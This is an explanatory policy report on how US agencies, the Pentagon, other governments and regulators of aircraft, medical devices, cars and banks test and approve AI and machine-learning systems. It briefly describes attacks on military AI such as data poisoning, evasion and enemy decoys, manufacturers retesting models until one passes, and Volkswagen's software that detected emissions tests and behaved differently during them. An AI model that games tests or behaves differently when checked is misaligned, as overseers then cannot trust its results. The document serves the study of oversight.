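In the 2025 inventories, agencies determined that 110 AI uses presumed to be high-impact were not. They labelled about four times as many high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. FedScoop reported that 59% of uses at Veterans Affairs were high-impact, compared with two of nearly 450 at Health and Human Services. Differences in the agencies' work could explain some of this gap, but it is surprising that a health department would have so few high-impact uses.

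In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, encouraged agencies to read "high-impact" narrowly. According to Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, OPM told agencies that AI which helps evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work has supplied the justification for the decision. It wanted to reassure agencies that had treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact, and it reminded them that the label doesn't prohibit a use.

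Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this conclusion. A tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them will probably strongly affect who gets hired, even though a person makes the decision.

He is right, and OPM's reasoning has another problem. An agency needs a test to find out whether its officials really review applications independently. For instance, it could take applications that the AI recommends rejecting and show the recommendation to only half of the officials. If the officials who see it reject 70% of the applicants and the others reject 40%, the AI is changing the result for 30 applicants in every 100. But under OPM's reading, an agency can skip compulsory testing by asserting that its officials aren't swayed.

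Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested to FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would be clearer, but it would also cover minor uses, such as a spell checker for decision letters, so OMB would need lighter requirements for those.

### What auditors have found

The Small Business Administration (SBA) reported no high-impact uses of AI in April. In September 2026, its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them. Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the inspector general singled out a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, which was missing from the SBA's inventory. The SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir in January for a fraud prevention pilot.

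SBA managers said the use was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and M-25-21 supports that view because it lists fraud detection among the uses presumed to be high-impact. Pilot status could exempt the SBA from the seven practices only if its chief AI officer had certified the pilot. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

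The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reached a milder conclusion about DHS in February 2026, finding that the department's January inventory contained the required information. *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports this finding but adds that the entries give little detail about how well immigration enforcement tools perform. GAO's finding also predates the July changes. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even minimal transparency standards.

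In a March 2026 report on privacy, GAO also found that OMB's guidance had not clearly explained how agencies should evaluate and audit AI that processes sensitive information, according to *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026). These audits examined records, procedures and guidance, so they do not show how accurate any agency's AI is.

In September 2026, DHS issued a directive that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. One of those bans forbids relying solely on AI to arrest someone or deny them benefits. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the change alarmed experts. A waiver must still be consistent with the law and governmentwide policy, including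 M-25-21, but M-25-21 already lets the same officer waive its practices.

### The right to test what an agency buys

An agency that rents access to a model can test it only as far as the contract and the software allow. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), a companion to M-25-21 issued the same day, calls for agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI under contracts that let them keep monitoring and evaluating it. Each agency still has to negotiate what its vendor will provide.

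M-26-04, issued in December 2025 to enforce an executive order against "woke AI", covers only large language models. It requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to be politically neutral. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that agencies must put these requirements into new contracts and treat them as material to payment, so they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation.

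Agencies check compliance by collecting documents such as acceptable use policies and descriptions of the model and its data. According to Collins, OMB cautioned agencies against demanding sensitive technical details. M-26-04 gives buyers more information than they might otherwise get, but a model could meet the requirements for neutrality and truthfulness and still be unfit for use, for example because it misapplies the rules on housing benefit.

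The most specific right to test AI comes from a new contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers language models that handle government data, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors that it chooses, and may suspend use at any time. Contractors must provide an audit trail that includes a summary of the recorded steps when the system searches for information or acts as an agent. They can't train on government data without permission, which should help keep an agency's test questions secret.

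The clause is less helpful when a model changes. Contractors have seven days to report a material change, but only if it materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes the model less accurate or effective. A vendor that believes an update improves the model doesn't have to report it under this provision, even though the update could make the model worse at one agency's task. An agency should therefore rerun its tests on a schedule instead of waiting for a notice. The clause also gives the government the right to test but doesn't require any agency to do so.

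### Canada, the UK and Australia

Other governments divide binding rules from advice differently.

| Country | Binding on government bodies | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| US | The seven practices, for high-impact AI | How to test, and what result is good enough |
| Canada | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Guides on how to carry out its requirements |
| UK | Equality and data protection law; published records of algorithmic tools in central government | Cross-government AI testing framework |
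| Australia | Policy for the responsible use of AI in government | Technical standard for government's use of AI |

Canada's directive is the closest to M-25-21, and it has a clearer scope. It covers technology that assists or replaces human judgement in administrative decisions, so a department can't avoid it by arguing that the AI only assists a person. The department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. From the second level up, the department must have at least one expert review the system and publish the review or a summary. The expert can be an academic, a contractor or a government specialist, so the review may not come from outside government.

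The Canadian directive also requires departments to test for bias before launch and monitor the results, but like M-25-21 it sets no accuracy threshold. Departments score themselves, and one that earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risks gets 15% off its risk score. This could lower a system's score from 55% to about 47%, which moves it from the third level to the second and removes the requirement for a human decision-maker.

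Australia's technical standard covers testing in more detail, with criteria for each stage of a system's life from design to retirement. Some criteria are "required" and others "recommended", but "required" means only that an agency must meet them to comply with the standard. The binding duties come from the separate policy, under which agencies must name accountable officials and, since an update in December 2025, assess the impact of certain uses.

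The UK's testing framework is guidance, so departments don't have to follow it. But British public bodies also have legal duties that can require testing, and people can enforce them in court. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident. The force had never checked, directly or through independent verification, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons.

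The court held that the force had breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, and that the manufacturer's secrecy did not excuse this failure. The court did not find that the software was biased, and Bridges did not have to prove that it was in order to challenge the lack of testing.

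## How do armed forces test and approve AI-enabled systems?

OMB's rule for civilian agencies doesn't cover national security systems, so the Pentagon sets its own requirements for AI in weapons, surveillance and planning. It had a large testing organisation long before it used machine learning, and has mostly fitted AI into it. Since September 2025, the Defense Department has also called itself the Department of War, so its recent documents use both names.

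Pentagon testing has two main stages. In developmental testing, which is mostly verification, engineers check whether a system meets its specification. In operational testing, which is validation, ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions, often against people playing the enemy. For missile-warning software, a developmental test might measure how many recorded launches it detects, while an operational test would show whether a tired crew acts on the warning in time.

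| Body | Role in testing AI |
|---|---|
| The armed services | Build or buy systems and test them, using operational test agencies that are separate from the teams running each programme |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Oversees developmental testing |
| Chief Digital and AI Officer | Issues guidance on testing AI and helps develop shared tools |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Approves operational test plans for major programmes and evaluates the results |

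DOT&E is the most independent of these. It is part of the Pentagon but separate from the services that buy the weapons, and it reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. Congress created the office in 1983, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. By law, a major weapon programme can't move to full production until it has completed initial operational testing.

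### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

Both kinds have to go through "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. These steps should provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will:

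- work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures
- stay within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator
- be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure.

The directive gives no number for any of these. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The 2012 version said that testing would "ensure" these results. Paul Scharre, in an annotated copy from the think tank CNAS (2023), calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more accurate, since no realistic amount of testing could ensure that a learned component will work against a new countermeasure.

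Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research under secretary for the first and the acquisition under secretary for the second. They check that adequate test plans exist before development begins, and before fielding they check that testers assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and showed that troops can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. DOT&E has a nonvoting representative on the group that advises these officials.

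Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles and drones, and certain non-lethal weapons used against equipment. All of these weapons must still pass the required tests. But the directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets.

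The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The testing rules still apply, but no senior official has to confirm that the testing was good enough. Human Rights Watch (2023) and a Harvard Law School clinic urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. They also noted that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them.

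### The 2024 manual on operational testing

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent test set that developers never see, in addition to the usual training, validation and test sets. The independent set has to represent real operations and include conditions that the training data lacked.

Testers also get more access than most civilian buyers. The programme manager must give them the training data and the model's technical specifications, and they advise on contract terms that would let them examine the model's trained parameters. They must try attacks such as data poisoning, where an enemy corrupts the training data, and evasion, where an enemy disguises an input to fool the model. Once the system is in use, they support monitoring and the ability to return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems.

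The manual sets no minimum number of trials and no pass mark. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The Pentagon deployed generative AI without waiting for those procedures. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform offering generative models to its 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Much of that use is probably harmless office work, but the manual offers no guidance on identifying harmful uses.

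Pentagon guidebooks, such as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), partly fill such gaps. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals state what is required, while guidebooks explain how to do it.

### What makes military testing harder

An enemy can cause distribution shift on purpose. Suppose a target recogniser gets 2% of ordinary scenes wrong but 60% of scenes containing a certain decoy. If 1% of test scenes contain the decoy, testers will measure an error rate of 2.6%. If the enemy then discovers that the decoy works and puts it in half of all scenes, the rate rises to 31%. Testers can't correct for this in advance by estimating how common the decoy will be, because the enemy chooses how often to use it.

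Data on real targets is scarce as well. An army may have only a few photographs of a rival's newest vehicle and no way to obtain one for testing. If testers manage 30 independent live trials and the system succeeds in all of them, they can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 10% of the time. Under the manual, testers can add synthetic data and simulations, but these may leave out the conditions that would cause the system to make mistakes in the field.

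Frequent updates are hard to avoid when the enemy keeps adapting, and each one weakens the earlier test evidence. The directive requires testers to check that a change hasn't degraded critical safety features. It requires a new senior review only if the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those approved, and it does not specify how much retraining amounts to a substantial difference. However, NSPM-11 calls for contracts or other means to stop suppliers from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval, a stronger protection than the notice civilian agencies get under GSA's clause.

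The operator is part of the system too. If software proposes a wrong target 5% of the time and operators with a minute to decide catch 80% of these mistakes, 1% of its proposals lead to attacks on the wrong target. If operators have five seconds and catch only 20%, 4% do. Testing the software alone would give the same result in both cases. The manual therefore requires testers to evaluate the human and machine together, including whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it goes wrong.

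Changing the operator's job would make earlier tests less relevant. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine that envisions AI starting actions while people monitor it. The doctrine also says future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets.

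Finally, the military classifies many test results because an enemy could use them to choose its decoys. Independent checking then depends on people inside the government with security clearances, so their number and authority matter more than they would for a civilian system.

### What the 2021 and 2023 studies recommended

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, concluded in 2021 that the Pentagon had to adapt its testing policies and tools to AI. It also wanted NIST to provide standards and measures for judging whether AI systems deserve confidence. The commission judged that autonomous weapons could be used lawfully if they were properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorised their use.

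In 2023, a National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. It recommended continuous testing throughout a system's life, more work on attacks against AI, and a senior leader to champion the effort.

The Pentagon has since adopted much of this, at least in written policy. The 2024 manual requires testing throughout a system's life and covers attacks on AI, although neither study necessarily prompted it. NIST's general standard has progressed more slowly. Pentagon policy still divides responsibility for testing AI among several offices.

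### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 people to 30 civilians and 15 service members. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. A letter from Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) cites reporting that DOT&E's budget would fall by 80%.

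The services still run their own tests. According to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials thought the staff cut might reduce the quality of DOT&E's second opinions without affecting safety. But DOT&E has also stopped overseeing some programmes. An earlier letter from Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office cites the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft as an example. If DOT&E stopped overseeing an AI-enabled weapon, the weapon would still have to be tested, but DOT&E would no longer approve its test plan.

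Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy put more weight on speed. GovCIO Media reports that the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth listing test and evaluation among the barriers the department now treats as "operational risks". Directive 3000.09 and the manual are largely department policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive much of both.

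Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that another policy adopted in January requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. If suppliers can't limit their models to uses they consider suitable, the Pentagon's own testers have to find out which uses are unsuitable.

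The board can't waive requirements that Congress writes into law. Recent defence authorisation acts require the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes to Directive 3000.09 and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The act for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under the directive, and orders a new team to develop, by June 2027, a common framework for assessing the department's AI models. This could make results easier to compare, but it wouldn't ensure that the tests are good.

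In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's 2021 principles on responsible AI. However, four officials said their project's requirements didn't align with those principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

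Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department. Even if they were a random sample, three out of 10 would be consistent with a department-wide rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The finding on staff is firmer. The office that helps to teach the principles was allowed to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

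### Speed and evidence

The department's best argument for faster approval is that delay also leads to deaths. Suppose 20 drones attack a base each month, its current defences stop half of them, and a new system would stop 80%. During six more months of testing, 36 extra drones would get through (20 × 6 × 0.3). Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone systems in September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Approval offices must also use test results from other parts of the government and issue interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk.

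Reusing test results is sensible if the conditions are similar. But the calculation above assumes that the new system stops 80% of drones, which the base can't know without tests. If it actually stopped 40%, fielding it early as a replacement would leave the base worse off.

The department also wants to learn from combat. Project Agincourt, a programme that Hegseth launched in September 2026 to speed up the use of autonomous systems, would use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which ones to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat shows how a system performs against a real enemy, which a test range cannot. But troops may see that a drone hit something without learning whether it was the right target. Bystanders also share the risk, as they do with Waymo's cars.

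National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a joint task force responsible for operational testing, training and deployment of these systems. A Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would create a robotics command with its own operational test authority. Testers who also deploy the weapons will know what troops need, but they will be less independent than DOT&E. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support for the command in Congress was weak, so it may never be created in that form.

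Critics fear that haste will cause accidents and lose the evidence that could prevent them. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego also warned that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or civilians, so that the host country restricts US access to its bases (Gallego, 2026). Tests that cover only accidental failures would miss this risk.

CNAS (2025) recommends adapting test safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because the failure of an uncrewed vehicle poses a different risk to people than the failure of a crewed one. This would let testers run more trials in the same time, so some testing could become faster without producing less evidence.

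Speed is a good reason to shorten approval queues and accept more risk in an emergency, but a poor reason to cut the staff who measure that risk. A commander can reasonably use a system that fails 10% of the time if the alternative is worse, but only if testing has shown that the failure rate is 10% and not 40%.

### The UK and NATO

British policy, like the US directive, leaves the required level of reliability to each project. Since 2022, the UK has said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence added detailed rules on dependable AI in 2024. It also requires safety cases for military systems, a practice it kept after the Nimrod review. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible military AI include reliability and traceability. Its revised 2024 strategy calls for a shared network for testing AI across the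 alliance, but each member still approves its own weapons.

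## How do regulators approve machine learning in aircraft, medical devices, cars and banks?

Armed forces approve their own systems, but a company that sells an aircraft, a medical device or a car has to satisfy an outside regulator. As the National Academies point out, the FAA usually gets involved early in the development of a safety system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates US cars, more often gets involved near the end. Bank supervisors mostly expect banks to check their own models.

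### Aircraft: assurance of the training process

Engineers can't trace a requirement to a line of code in a neural network, so EASA wants evidence about the data and the training instead. It calls this approach learning assurance.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down one side from requirements to code, then up the other side, testing each piece against the matching requirement. In 2020, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean extended the V to a W for machine learning. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the steps are roughly as follows.

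1. The developers write the requirements and define the operational domain, such as paved runways in daylight from up to 5 kilometres away.
2. They collect and label images, show that the images cover that domain, and keep the training, validation and test sets apart.
3. They choose a type of network, train it and record how they did so.
4. They test the trained network on images it has not seen. This completes the first V.
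5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, for instance by storing its parameters with fewer digits.
6. They test the converted network on that computer, because the conversion can change its answers.
7. They confirm that the evidence covers every requirement, and someone independent reviews the data and the training. This completes the second V.

EASA set out detailed objectives for this process in a March 2024 concept paper. One objective is to quantify how well the network will perform on new inputs. For example, if the runway network fails on 100 of 10,000 independent test images, its developers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 1.2%, provided the images are a fair sample of the declared domain.

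The concept paper is guidance. EASA first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025, in NPA 2025-07. According to EASA, the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications are general, but Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

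EASA also classifies AI by the role it leaves to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The 2025 proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of further guidance that explores Level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules.

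The FAA has moved more slowly towards rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and plans but creates no new requirements. The most important principle is to distinguish "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Regulators can at least use existing approval methods to examine learned AI as a fixed product. The FAA wants to start with low-risk uses and draw on industry standards. Until a standard exists, it agrees the requirements for novel technology with each applicant.

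### The joint aviation standard and what it leaves out

Both regulators have been waiting for a standard that SAE International and EUROCAE began writing together in 2019. SAE, which writes engineering standards, calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE, its European partner in aviation, calls it ED-324. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Publication was then planned for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a later target, the third quarter of 2026.

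The first issue is narrow, and EASA's proposal is only somewhat broader.

| Type of machine learning | Joint standard, first issue | EASA's 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning (training on labelled examples), fixed before use | Included, up to level C | Included |
| Unsupervised learning (finding patterns without labels) | Excluded | Included |
| Reinforcement learning | Excluded; planned for the second issue | Left for later |
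| Generative AI | Excluded | Left for later |
| Systems that keep learning in service | Excluded | Outside the 2024 guidance on which EASA based its proposal |

Level C is the middle of the five software levels in DO-178C. On an airliner it corresponds to a "major" failure, one that noticeably reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload. If the hazard analysis finds that a failure could be worse than that, developers can't use the joint standard, so a network couldn't be the only safeguard against a crash.

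The limit is looser for small aircraft. EUROCAE notes in its annual report that many light aircraft need only level C software, even for a function whose failure would be catastrophic. On a plain reading, a learned component in such an aircraft could fall within the standard and still cause a fatal crash. Regulators already accept this trade-off for ordinary software because fewer people are on board, but reviewable code makes that trade-off tolerable, and a neural network doesn't have it.

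The limit also depends on the hazard analysis being right. Boeing's engineers rated unintended activation of MCAS, a conventional program that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down, as a "major" failure in normal flight. In 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on two aircraft, and the resulting crashes killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the fleet for 20 months. A similar misjudgement could put a neural network under the level C limit when it belongs above it.

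Under the joint standard, a model is fixed once it enters service. Developers must verify a retrained model as a new version, and changes that could appreciably affect the aircraft's safety need the regulator's approval. EASA is less strict about AI tools that approved organisations use on the ground. Such a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output (EASA, 2026). A maintenance tool that suggests which parts to inspect might be exempt, but only if engineers also find the parts it missed.

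Aviation regulators have approved very little machine learning so far. EASA's paper, written for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, describes AI assistance for pilots and air traffic controllers as something the industry is exploring. It names no approved product.

### Medical devices: three routes to market

By July 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public list of authorised AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,200 entries, most of them for radiology. Manufacturers can bring a device to market by three main routes.

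| Route | Type of device | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to a device already lawfully on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
| De Novo classification | New, with low or moderate risk | Suitable controls give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | Highest risk | Reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials |

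The FDA has cleared the great majority of AI devices through 510(k). The manufacturer of a program that flags bleeding in brain scans might compare its accuracy on stored scans with that of a program already on sale. FDA staff review this evidence but don't usually test the program themselves. The manufacturer doesn't normally have to show that patients do better in hospitals that use the program.

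A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from FDA review, if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA and software companies have disagreed about which programs qualify, and Epic's original sepsis model reached hospitals without FDA authorisation. The exemption relies on a person's independent judgement, as does OPM's reading of the federal hiring rules.

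### How much evidence do authorised medical devices have?

In 2024, researchers led by Sammy Chouffani El Fassi reported in *Nature Medicine* that they had found no published clinical validation data for 226 of 521 authorisations of AI devices, or 43%. Another 144 had been validated retrospectively, on records of past patients, and 148 prospectively, on patients followed from the start of a study. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial.

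Manufacturers also give the FDA confidential evidence, so data may exist even when none has been published. But a hospital needs to know whether the patients in the study resembled its own, and it can't check that against evidence it can't see. The sepsis model is an example of how badly a tool can perform when nobody checks.

Branden Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that, of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 (6%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, which accounted for 109 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

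These figures are hard to interpret as a failure rate. A recall often means a software fix rather than removal from the market, and some recalls had nothing to do with the learned component. The figures may also understate failures, because many of the devices were new and there had been little time to recall them. The larger omission is probably errors that nobody traces to the device. If a program misses a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the error looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis.

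### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device normally has to make a new submission to the FDA. This discourages manufacturers from updating models that could improve with new data. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

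FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, describes three parts to a plan. For the brain scan program, they might look like this.

- **The changes.** The manufacturer may retrain the model on images from new types of scanner.
- **The method.** Each new version has to find at least 90% of the bleeds in 300 fresh scans that contain one, without raising more false alarms than the current version. The plan also covers how the manufacturer will collect data, release the update and tell users.
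- **The impact assessment.** The manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, such as worse performance on old scanners, and how it will control them.

A change outside the plan still needs a new submission. The manufacturer couldn't use this plan to add tumour detection, for instance, because that would be a new intended use.

A plan suits machine learning much better than a rule that treats every retraining as a new product, and it forces the manufacturer to choose a pass mark before seeing the results. Its weakness is that the manufacturer runs the tests and may run them many times. A new version that finds only 88% of bleeds on average still has about a one in six chance of reaching the 90% pass mark on a test of 300 scans. If the manufacturer trains ten such versions and tests each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is over 80%. A good plan would limit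 the number of attempts or make the manufacturer report the failed ones too.

### Cars: self-certification and type approval

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale. It buys some vehicles to test, investigates possible defects, and can order a recall. The federal standards mostly concern physical equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and none includes a test of how well an automated system drives. An automated car with ordinary controls can therefore meet every standard even if no one outside the company has tested its driving.

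Some states add their own checks. California requires companies to get permits to test driverless cars and to carry paying passengers, and it can suspend those permits.

In Europe, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before sale, usually after a separate technical service has tested it and examined the manufacturer's documents. Many of the requirements come from UN regulations. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It requires track tests and an audit of how the manufacturer analysed the hazards and tested the system. In December 2021, Germany's road authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this regulation.

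Regulation 157 also contains something that is rare in rules about AI, a numerical definition of a crash the system must avoid. Suppose a slower car cuts in ahead, after visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. The automated car has to avoid a collision if the time left before impact, in seconds, is more than

v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35,

where v is the speed at which the gap is closing, in metres per second. The first term comes from braking at 6 metres per second every second, and the 0.35 seconds allows for the system to react. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a distance of 11.8 metres. A technical service can set up that situation on a track and see whether the car passes.

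The formula works because the rule covers one task on one kind of road. No list of such formulas could cover every situation a robotaxi might meet in a city. For fully automated vehicles, the EU's 2022 rules rely more heavily on the manufacturer's safety case, and initially limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year. A broader UN regulation, drafted for a vote in June 2026, also centres on a safety case, with audits, tests and monitoring in service.

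The rules for software updates differ in the same way. A US manufacturer can send new driving software to its cars without NHTSA's approval, as long as the cars still meet the federal standards. Under UN Regulation 156, a manufacturer needs an approved system for managing updates and has to go back to the authority if an update affects something the authority approved.

Type approval can fail too. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced pollution until it ended. This also worked in the US, where regulators must approve a car's emissions, though not its driving, before sale. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

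### The Cruise recall

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging the woman about 6 metres underneath it.

The car's fallback was to pull over, which is sensible after most minor collisions but was terrible here because a person was trapped under the car. A test before release would have caught this only if someone had thought of that situation, and it might easily not have come up in a few million more miles of ordinary driving.

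Checks after release caught the problem, but only after a serious injury. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. Cruise then recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software. It later admitted giving NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging. California could act quickly because Cruise needed the state's permission to operate. NHTSA had no such approval to withdraw, and would have had to establish a safety defect to force a recall.

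The National Academies committee wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it enters broad use, with less reliance on investigations after accidents. It also suggests boards, similar to those that review medical research on people, to examine the risks of a deployment in advance and again as it develops. Such boards would suit robotaxis, because their deployment is already an experiment involving the public. A board might also have failed to anticipate the trapped pedestrian, but it could have asked how the car responds when it can't identify what it has hit.

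### Banks: validation by the bank itself

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, estimate possible losses and look for money laundering. Supervisors don't approve most of these models individually. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 that told banks how to check their models themselves. It said that people with some independence from a model's developers and users should validate the model, and it became an influential template for checking models inside an organisation.

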